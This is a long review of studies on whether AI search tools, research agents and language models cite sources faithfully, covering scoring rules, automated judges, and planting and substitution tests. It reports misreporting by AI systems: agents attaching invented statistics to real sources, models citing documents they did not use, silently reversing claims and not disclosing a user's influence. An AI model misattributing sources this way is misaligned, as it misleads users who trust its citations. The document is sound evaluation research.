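Onweller's team then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches or similar actions) that two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. Support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 78.6% at 2 calls to 45.9% at 10 and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, making the average drop across the two models 42 percentage points. The rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

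The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its context is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment covers only two models, and the scores at 2 calls are probably based on few citations. The way the software scores citations may also explain part of the fall.

The software checks each citation separately. If a sentence combines a fact from one page with a fact from another, neither page supports the whole sentence, and both citations fail. In ALCE, the same sentence would pass because the classifier evaluates the passages together. An agent that searches more presumably writes more such sentences, so its score could fall even if every fact in the report had a source.

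The software also relies on an assumption about which sentences a citation covers. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Models do often use one citation for several sentences, but if the citation is meant only for the last of four, the software may record three failures that a human reader wouldn't count.

The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps two or three screens of text. The paper gives no such limit for the judge of factual support, but if the same limit applied, that judge would have missed any evidence further down the page.

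### How automated judges go wrong

The paper doesn't name the model that judged support. The researchers calibrated that judge by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its decisions. The same group later tested how reliable such judges are in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They prepared one long report on subjects from black holes to beekeeping and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. Six models labelled all 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. Eight models then judged the pairs.

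The judges were good at catching planted errors. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest ones, such as crediting the wrong person or mixing true and false details, and nearly all claims that reversed the source's meaning. They were much worse at recognising citations that did support their claims, rejecting between 18% and 47% of them depending on the model. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but no judge was clearly better than the others on factual support.

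If the judge in *Cited but Not Verified* made the same kind of mistake, the paper's scores are too low. Suppose a judge rejects 30% of good citations and never accepts a bad one. A model with 68% good citations would then score 48%, which is what GPT-5.4 scored. Nobody can make this correction with any confidence, though, because a report full of planted errors isn't typical, and three of the eight judges passed too many citations for factual support overall. Models' judgments are especially unreliable in hard cases. On the 115 support decisions where the six labelling models disagreed, each matched the human's final label only 43% to 67% of the time.

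Much of the difficulty comes from partial support. ALCE's classifier outputs only yes or no, so it cannot identify a passage that supports only part of a sentence. Human annotators can, and when Gao's team asked them to check the scores, they counted a partly supporting citation as good if the sentence as a whole was fully supported. Under that rule, passage 4 in the lighthouse answer would count and precision would be 80%. The classifier matched the annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements but only 77.6% of precision judgements.

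The classifier's errors matter more when a system uses its score to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%. Recall as judged by human annotators rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so almost half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the classifier overrated.

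Numbers are hard to verify when the source doesn't state them outright. Leung's team prompted the judge to check whether the page contains the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. A judge that takes this literally would reject the film trilogy's total of 558 minutes, although the sum is correct and most readers would accept it. But one that is too lenient can accept a figure that belongs to a different year.

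Judges also lack context, because both papers from this group send them a single sentence and the page, without the rest of the report. Given a sentence like "It opened in 1874", the judge has to guess what "it" is. Researchers now often split an answer into small claims that make sense alone and have a language model judge them. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this shift from checking whole sentences with entailment models. Small claims also make partial support easier to handle, because the supported half of a sentence can pass while the other half fails.

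### Why some audits report much higher scores

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the largest recent audit of AI search, used this approach and reached a far more favourable result. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. It found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and vaguer support for 4.4%. The remaining 11.0% were claims that the cited pages didn't mention (7.0% of all claims), contradicted (2.7%), or disagreed with one another about (1.4%).

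One of the contradicted claims was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A person who knew little about spaceflight could easily read the pages and miss the difference.

The audit's judge looks reliable. Two annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were too generous. The splitting step was weaker. It missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of summaries, and the 11% figure doesn't cover those missed facts. The software also couldn't read social media sites, including YouTube, the site the summaries cited most often, so a claim supported only by a video would have counted as unsupported.

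These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that AI Overviews cite about twice as accurately as GPT-5.4. The summaries are short and many concern sport and entertainment, while the research agents were answering questions chosen to be hard. The audit of AI Overviews also used far more lenient scoring rules. A claim passes if any page cited anywhere in the summary supports it, and the typical summary cites eight pages. Vague support counts as well. For example, one summary said the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at 10:30 p.m. None of its sources gave that time for 2026, but one gave it for the 2025 ceremony and another mentioned the usual length of the show, and the audit counted the claim as supported.

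Some benchmarks are even more lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, measures precision with a prompt that accepts a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. The lighthouse answer shows how much the choice of rule matters, assuming that the judge is accurate and that five sources don't mention the opening to visitors.

| Scoring rule | Score for the lighthouse answer |
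|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues: each source alone must support the whole sentence | 1 of 5 citations (20%) |
| Gao and colleagues, automatic precision: the sentence needs full support and the citation must not be irrelevant | 3 of 5 citations (60%) |
| Xu and colleagues: any cited page may support a small claim | 5 of 7 claims (71%) |
| Gao and colleagues, human precision: partial support counts if the sentence has full support | 4 of 5 citations (80%) |
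| *DEEPRUBRIC*: some key points are enough | 5 of 5 citations (100%) |

The same answer scores anywhere from 20% to 100% depending on the scoring rule, so a support score means little unless the rule is given. Comparing two products is useful only if one team tested both in the same way. Stricter rules suit a reader who clicks on one link and expects that source to support the whole sentence, while more lenient rules suit a reader who wants to know whether the answer as a whole has a basis in its sources.

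### Where research systems lose their sources

None of these audits can show why an unsupported sentence ended up in the answer. In many research systems, a searcher agent finds and condenses pages, a researcher agent writes notes from them, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through this chain in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026). They tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a common benchmark, on 20 research requests.

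Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, the researchers first compared the report-writing agent's output with the material it had received. If the sentence matched that material and carried the right citations, they checked the agent that had supplied the material, and so on until they found where the error began.

They distinguished four kinds of error. The agent may have written something that none of its material supported, which they called a hallucination. It may have relied on notes that had no citation. It may have used cited notes but left out the citation. Or it may have kept only some of the citations the sentence needed.

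The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the system had some basis for the sentence in its notes but hadn't kept a record of the source or had failed to cite it. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and some reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. So a low recall score doesn't necessarily mean a system makes things up.

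Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports, and the orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators, and Hirsch's team think this explains the difference, although they didn't test the same system with different models. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault. When a report's required structure calls for information the agent hasn't found, the agent may fill the gap from its parametric memory.

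The least accurate agent doesn't necessarily introduce most of the errors in the final report. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes and the orchestrator in 30.9%, but many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. Short extracts from a single page had the lowest error rate, at 3.8%.

This suggested two simple repairs, which the team tested separately: replacing the researcher's notes with the extracts themselves, and telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 requests, each change raised recall from about 65% to about 70% without making the reports worse. The standard error of each figure, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is three to four points. That is not much less than the gain, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. The judge is also imperfect and agreed with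 human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

### News assistants and sources that support the wrong answer

News is a hard test for citations because the facts are often too recent for the model to have learned in training, and several outlets report the same event with different details. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found that all of them were bad at citing news.

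Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories published that day. The best four chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without options.

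Chatbots that cited sources more often weren't noticeably more accurate. GPT-5 gave a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six systems in accuracy, with 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 84.7% of its answers, and ranked third with 93.7%. Six systems are too few to rule out a connection, but readers can't take the presence of links as a sign of quality.

The researchers also classified the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the same subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots asked about this in Hindi found English-language pages that gave the share as 10% to 12%, and answered from those. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3% of errors.

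Suzgun's team didn't check each claim against its cited page, so their results can't be compared with the support scores for research agents. But the sailors example would pass any of the tests in this section, because the English page does give the higher figure. The chatbot's mistake was in choosing that source. A reader who opened the link would see the same figure and probably be reassured. They would find out that other sources disagree only if they looked for them.

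Search summaries may be more exposed to bad sources than chatbots are. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test measured accuracy and didn't score citations, but a cited page can support a claim and still mislead the reader if its story is false.

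## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

As the Berlin example showed, an answer taken from a document can look exactly like one that merely agrees with it. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because for each one we still can't tell whether the model used the document.

Researchers edit the documents and run the model again. They often use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token, so that the same input gives the same answer and any difference between two runs comes from the edit. In a planting test, they copy a few words of the answer into a passage that doesn't support it and see whether the citation moves there. In a substitution test, they replace a fact with a false claim in every passage and see whether the answer changes.

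### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues designed the original planting test and ran it on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model answered a question, they took a phrase it had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The model then answered the same question with the altered document in its context. Adding "Emperor penguin" to an unrelated text doesn't make it evidence about penguins, so the researchers took a citation to that text as a sign of post-rationalisation.

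The result depended heavily on which document was altered. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had earlier cited it for another statement.

The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and the researchers chose those documents and phrases to elicit citations. It doesn't mean that 57% of the citations in an ordinary answer are unfaithful.

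Some features of the test also raise the reported rates. Wallat's team counted only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. For random documents, that left 936 of 1,344 questions, and the model cited the altered document in 116 of them, or about 12%. Out of all 1,344 questions, the rate would be about 9%. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document in addition to the right one. A document that the model had marked as relevant may also have contained some support for the answer before the researchers altered it. The researchers describe their test as preliminary and call for stricter controls.

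### A control without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan added such a control. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on about 500 questions from each of four collections. The model received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so an altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost one. The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage.

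In one case the question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the Wikipedia article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its context.

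To score a case, software finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage. But a model might have cited that passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which it does so without the planted words:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

They altered three kinds of passage, and the control worked out very differently for each.

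When the altered passage was one the search had returned but the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero by design. Deleting the four planted words restores the original input exactly, so the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The whole planted rate therefore counts as an effect of those words.

Swapping in a passage from another question could by itself have changed the citations, so the researchers measured the control. The control count was 17 citations in 7,625 cases, or 0.2%, across all the models they tested.

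| Question collection | Uncited passage from the same search (95% confidence interval) | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1% |

The first three collections draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth draws on other web pages and has longer answers. Four collections are too few to tell which difference explains RAGTruth's low rate. Passages from another question received roughly half to three-quarters as many citations as passages from the same search. This comparison is useful because a passage from the same search may already contain part of the answer. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document.

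The control mattered most for passages that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. When the software counted a citation to the altered passage anywhere in the new answer, the planted rate was between 79% and 90%. Without any planted words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages the model already cited, so the high planted rate alone doesn't show unfaithful citation. Subtracting the control gives a negative effect on all four collections, from −10 to −21 percentage points, presumably because any edit disturbs some answers and a few existing citations disappear. When the software checked only the sentence that the planted words came from, the effect was positive, between 11% and 20%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

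### What a moved citation proves

The Heath Ledger case suggests that the citation had little to do with where the answer came from, but there are other possible explanations. The prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the edit, passage 4, a text about the Joker, did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan accept that the new citation could be read as following the prompt, but they didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this reading fits. It is implausible here because the planted phrase breaks off before naming the role, but four words from another sentence could contain most of a fact. Khan and Bhuyan also always put the planted words at the end of a passage, so part of the effect may come from a tendency to cite whatever is there.

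A moved citation also doesn't show that the model answered from memory. It could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 and then chosen which passage to cite by matching words. The answer would depend on the retrieved text, and only the citation would be wrong. The test can also miss answers from memory. A model that names the Joker actor from memory, and then reliably cites the passage that best supports its answer, would keep citing passage 1 and pass.

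The planting test directly measures how easily stray words attract a citation. If planting four words can move a marker, that marker is poor evidence of where a sentence came from. The results are better evidence of how the model chooses markers than of how it finds answers.

The name-matching that van Dort and Heuss found inside Llama 3.1 8B is a similar process. To trace it, they ran the model on each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form, and copied internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) from one run into the other. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activations at the answer, "Kampala", should have been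 among the most important, but they weren't.

Van Dort and Heuss argue from this that researchers have to look inside the model to establish whether a citation is faithful, because tests of inputs and outputs can't. Their own experiment doesn't establish faithfulness either, because they traced how the model decides to cite but not how it produces the answer.

### Changing the fact in every passage

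A substitution test checks the answer instead of the citation marker. Abbas and colleagues start with a number, often a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false number throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, that number came from the passages. If it repeats the original number, which is no longer in its input, that number came from its weights. They exclude cases where the number also appears in the question, since the model could read it there.

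For example, the passages for a question about the Seljuk Empire were changed to give the year 1866. Qwen2.5 7B still answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, but the model took the year from its sources, so the test counts it as relying on them.

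Abbas and his co-authors tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, each on 800 questions from the ASQA collection. They also counted how often the sentence with the disputed number had a citation.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from memory with a citation | Answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
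| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often failed to cite anything. With the other four, a reader could infer almost nothing from a citation marker about where the number came from.

These citations were also wrong in a way a reader could have caught. No passage still contained the original number, so when a model answered from memory and added a citation, the cited text gave a different number or none. When the same four models took a number from the passages, they cited a passage that contained it in 86% to 99.5% of cases, so they were able to cite correctly. Outside an experiment, the passages would usually agree with the model's memory, and a reader who checked would find nothing wrong.

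### What changes the rate

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often. The evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, because the confidence intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory almost twice as often as Qwen2.5 7B, and its measured rate was also higher than the 14B Qwen model's.

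The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the date. The figures in the table come from shifts of 18 to 40 years.

| Shift in the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years from the truth is arguably showing good judgement. Abbas et al. therefore say their test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. They say this resistance comes closest to measuring the source of an answer when the false date is plausible, and they regard the smallest shift as the fairest setting.

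Qwen2.5 7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples of cited answers. The rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

The test could easily undercount answers that the model gave from memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the 425 answers that the researchers checked this way. When it saw the edited passages, it used the false number in 191 of those 220 cases, so the test labels all 191 as relying on the passages. The model did rely on them in the edited run, but that doesn't show it needed them in the original run, when they agreed with its memory.

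Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models did worse on documents with fictitious names and facts in place of familiar ones, but that their wrong answers rarely matched the original facts. A substitution test cannot classify such answers. Abbas and his co-authors discarded 19% to 24% of their cases because the answer contained neither the original number nor the false one.

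The test covers only numbers. About 70% of ASQA answers contained a number the researchers could change, compared with 16.5% for ELI5, whose questions call for long explanations, and 21.8% for QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory 4.5% of the time on ELI5 and 2.4% on QAMPARI, but these rates reflect only four and three such cases.

### Titles that gave the answer away

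An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates. The software had changed the number in the body of each passage but not in its title. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have read the title, but the test counted its answer as coming from memory.

The researchers discovered the problem when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels differed in 18 of 97 cases, and the titles caused 15 of those disagreements. Correcting the titles, and dropping cases where the number remained in the question, lowered every rate that the team measured both with and without these changes.

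| Model and question collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The researchers say the mistake roughly doubled their figures, although the old rate for QAMPARI was almost seven times the new one. The old rates were all between 12% and 22%, and the researchers at first thought this consistency showed that the finding was robust. Anyone who edits documents to test a model could make a similar mistake, since a date may also remain in a caption or web address, or be clear from a related fact such as someone's age.

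### A model that noticed the edits

Qwen2.5 14B often gave the false number and then questioned it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year of 2029, with citations, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and "could be an error in the provided information". In 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records, it gave both numbers and questioned the information. The 7B model did this once, Llama five times and the smaller models never.

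The 14B model still objected in 43 cases when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, which produced no impossible results. This suggests that the objections weren't only a reaction to impossible dates.

How to count these answers is partly a matter of choice. Abbas and his co-authors treat them as relying on the passages because the model reported the planted number. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was automatically labeled as relying on the passages, but the annotators thought the model had answered from memory. Most of those answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

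An objection of this kind is good behaviour, and probably more useful to the user than silently following either the document or memory. But it makes test results for more capable models harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a planted error may not treat the document as it would an ordinary one.

### Why 57%, 14% and 8% are not rival estimates

The headline figures from these experiments differ widely, and it would be a mistake to treat them as competing estimates of one quantity.

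| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Add a short phrase to one document | Add four words to one passage | Change a number in every passage |
| What counts | The model cites the altered document for the phrase | The matching sentence cites the altered passage | The answer keeps the original number |
| Out of | Answers that repeat the phrase | All cited sentences tested | Answers with a clear label |
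| Models | Command R+ | Qwen2.5 7B | Five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Result | 12%, 57% and 55% | 2.9% to 14.8% | 1.2% to 15.7% |

The drop from 57% to about 14% is partly due to different models. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the phrase didn't reappear and allowed only one citation per sentence. Their control doesn't explain the drop, because it subtracts nothing for uncited passages from the same search.

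The similar ranges in the two later experiments are largely a coincidence. Both tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions from QAMPARI, where the model moved its citation in 9.1% of cases but answered from memory in only 2.4%. That gap is uncertain because the prompts differed and the second figure rests on three cases, but the two tests needn't agree anyway. A model that reads the right passage but cites the wrong one can fail the planting test and pass the substitution test, while a model that ignores the passages but always cites the most relevant one can pass the planting test and fail the substitution test. Adding or averaging the rates would therefore make no sense, and none of them is the share of citations that a user of a search product would find to be unfaithful.

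### Evidence on frontier models

Every model in that table dates from 2024, and the only large one is Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, but all three derive from the same Qwen model. None of these experiments covers a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Abbas and his co-authors say that their method requires token probabilities that closed models don't expose. That requirement applies to the automatic detectors they scored against their labels. The substitution itself needs only the text of two answers, so someone with ordinary paid access to a closed model could run it by supplying the documents.

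*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether a document's format affects how GPT-5.4 cites it. Selvam and Ghosh saved everything the model read while searching the web to answer everyday questions, edited one document in the saved record, and had the model rewrite only the final answer. They picked pairs of documents that supported the same fact and rewrote one of them in two ways, as continuous prose and with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average. In one example about passport rules, the prose version got no citations and the structured version got three or four. It was unclear whether structure also made the model more likely to cite the document at all. Selvam and Ghosh stress that they measured how the model visibly credited documents, not whether it relied on them, but their result shows that GPT-5.4's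 citations depend on more than the facts in a document.

They also found that the model changed its decision about whether to cite a document in 15% of cases when they ran the identical input again. This random variation is about as large as the effect that Khan and Bhuyan measured under greedy decoding. A planting test on such a system would need repeated runs with and without the planted words, because its control rate would no longer be zero by design.

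*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested whether frontier models follow documents that contradict their own knowledge, without asking for citations. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the prompt told it that it had earlier given a different answer. Claude did so 94% of the time in that setting, but 85% when the conflict arose over several turns of conversation. Gemini also nearly always followed the document, except when the framing of the prompt favoured its own knowledge, where its rate dropped to 11.8%. These results give some reason to doubt that the rise with size in the Qwen family continues in frontier models. They also show that the results of a substitution test on these models would depend a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

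Models can be much less likely to report a source's false claim faithfully when the claim is sensitive. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the model's beliefs. Many of the claims concerned health, science or social groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written in 99% of cases when it agreed and 66.7% when it didn't. The gap grew with model size, from 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26 for the 70B version. Claude often refused openly, while some other models reversed the claim without saying so, which would be far more misleading next to a citation.

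*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing faithful citation on current models. The researchers gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's tentative suggestion of the answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any information that the answer depended on. Each model then answered four more times without the suggestion. The researchers counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four runs without it. Repeating the run guards against the random variation that Selvam and Ghosh found.

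Claude Opus 5.5 credited the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it was influential, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion most often, in 71% of influential cases and 65% of the others, so its statements barely helped to distinguish the two.

These rates can't stand in for the missing citation tests, because a user's guess isn't a retrieved document, and a model may have learned to cite documents but not to disclose a user's influence. Zhou and her co-authors did test smaller open models with retrieved passages, and found the opposite error. Before any extra training, Qwen3 8B tended to credit a passage even when removing it left the answer unchanged, much as the models in Abbas's experiment cited passages for numbers they had memorized.

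## Methods that trace a claim back to its source

Planting and substitution tests estimate how often a model's citations are unfaithful, but they don't show where a particular claim in an answer came from. Context attribution methods try to do this by scoring how much each passage in the model's input contributed to the claim. Most of them work by removing text, so they need no false facts and can run on an ordinary answer with its real sources.

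### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. Software keeps the wording of the claim fixed and computes how probable the model finds those words, first with all the passages in its input and then with one of them missing. The score of passage *i* is the drop in log-probability:

score(*i*) = log p(claim | question, all passages) − log p(claim | question, all passages except *i*)

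The probability of a claim is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to write the claim without the passage as with it.

Suppose a model receives two passages about a lighthouse and writes that it opened in 1874. The table gives invented probabilities for this claim in three situations.

| Passages in the input | Only passage 1 gives the year | Both passages give the year | Passage 1 gives the year, but the model already knows it |
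|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Score of passage 1** | **2.08** | **0.02** | **0.05** |

When only passage 1 gives the year, removing it makes the claim eight times less likely, so passage 1 scores 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Passage 2 correctly scores zero.

When both passages give the year, removing either one changes almost nothing because the model can still get the year from the other. Each therefore scores about 0.02, although the claim depends entirely on the pair. When the year is already in the model's weights, passage 1 scores 0.05 because the model would have written 1874 anyway. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that its content is already in the weights.

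### Repeated facts and known facts

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and financial filings. About a fifth of the questions in one collection depended on a fact that also appeared in full outside the location marked as the evidence, and corrections from human reviewers suggest that the true share is nearer a third. For example, one question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

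Yuan and colleagues then hid facts from four models, using only inputs that contained a second copy of the fact. When they hid only the marked location, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every copy they knew of. For the most recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94% and 53%, and some of that 53% stayed correct because the value was still visible elsewhere. Hiding one location would therefore often have made an answer seem independent of the document when it wasn't. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

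Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the model's answer depended on it, but no combination of removals shows which copy the model used. If a report cites page 34 for the 92% figure, removal alone can't rule out page 7 as the source.

A stricter definition of contribution makes the problem worse. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose crediting each part of the input only for information that the rest doesn't contain. They prove that two exact duplicates then both receive zero credit, which they consider an advantage because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, person A says to turn left, and person B repeats the advice. They argue that a good explanation would credit A and give B almost nothing. But nothing in their formula favors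 A, and if the two pieces of advice are identical, it credits neither.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests how attribution scores change when a model has already learned the relevant material. It compares scores for three open models before and after training on a set of cybersecurity documents. For the three methods based on the probability of the answer, scores for the same passages shifted downwards after training, and the order of the passages changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical.

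The researchers also tried to use the scores to distinguish passages in the training documents from passages the model hadn't trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was harsh because the labels recorded which collection a passage came from, not whether the model read it when answering. A model may well read a passage even if it learned the content in training.

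### Random removals and a fitted model

Leave-one-out also needs a separate run for every passage or sentence. ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences, and decide at random for each one whether to keep it.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original claim with only the kept sentences in the input.
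3. Repeat this with new random choices, typically 32 times or more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the results from the sentences kept.

The linear model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was in the input and 0 if it wasn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the claim, which can take any value, whereas a straight line fitted to probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, pushes most weights to zero on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This is why 32 runs were enough for an example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, for which leave-one-out would need 98.

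Random removal partly solves the problem of duplicates, because some runs leave out both copies. In the lighthouse example with the year in both passages, a line fitted to the four combinations (without the Lasso penalty) gives each passage a weight of 1.86, compared with 3.58 for passage 1 when it is the only source. The method detects that the passages matter, but it splits the credit between them.

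The linear model also fits badly in this case, because removing one copy has almost no effect until the other is removed too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this difficulty and suggest testing the fitted model on a few removals that weren't used to fit it. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, a marked passage with a copy elsewhere got about a third of the usual score, and the scores of all the copies added up to about what a single source normally gets.

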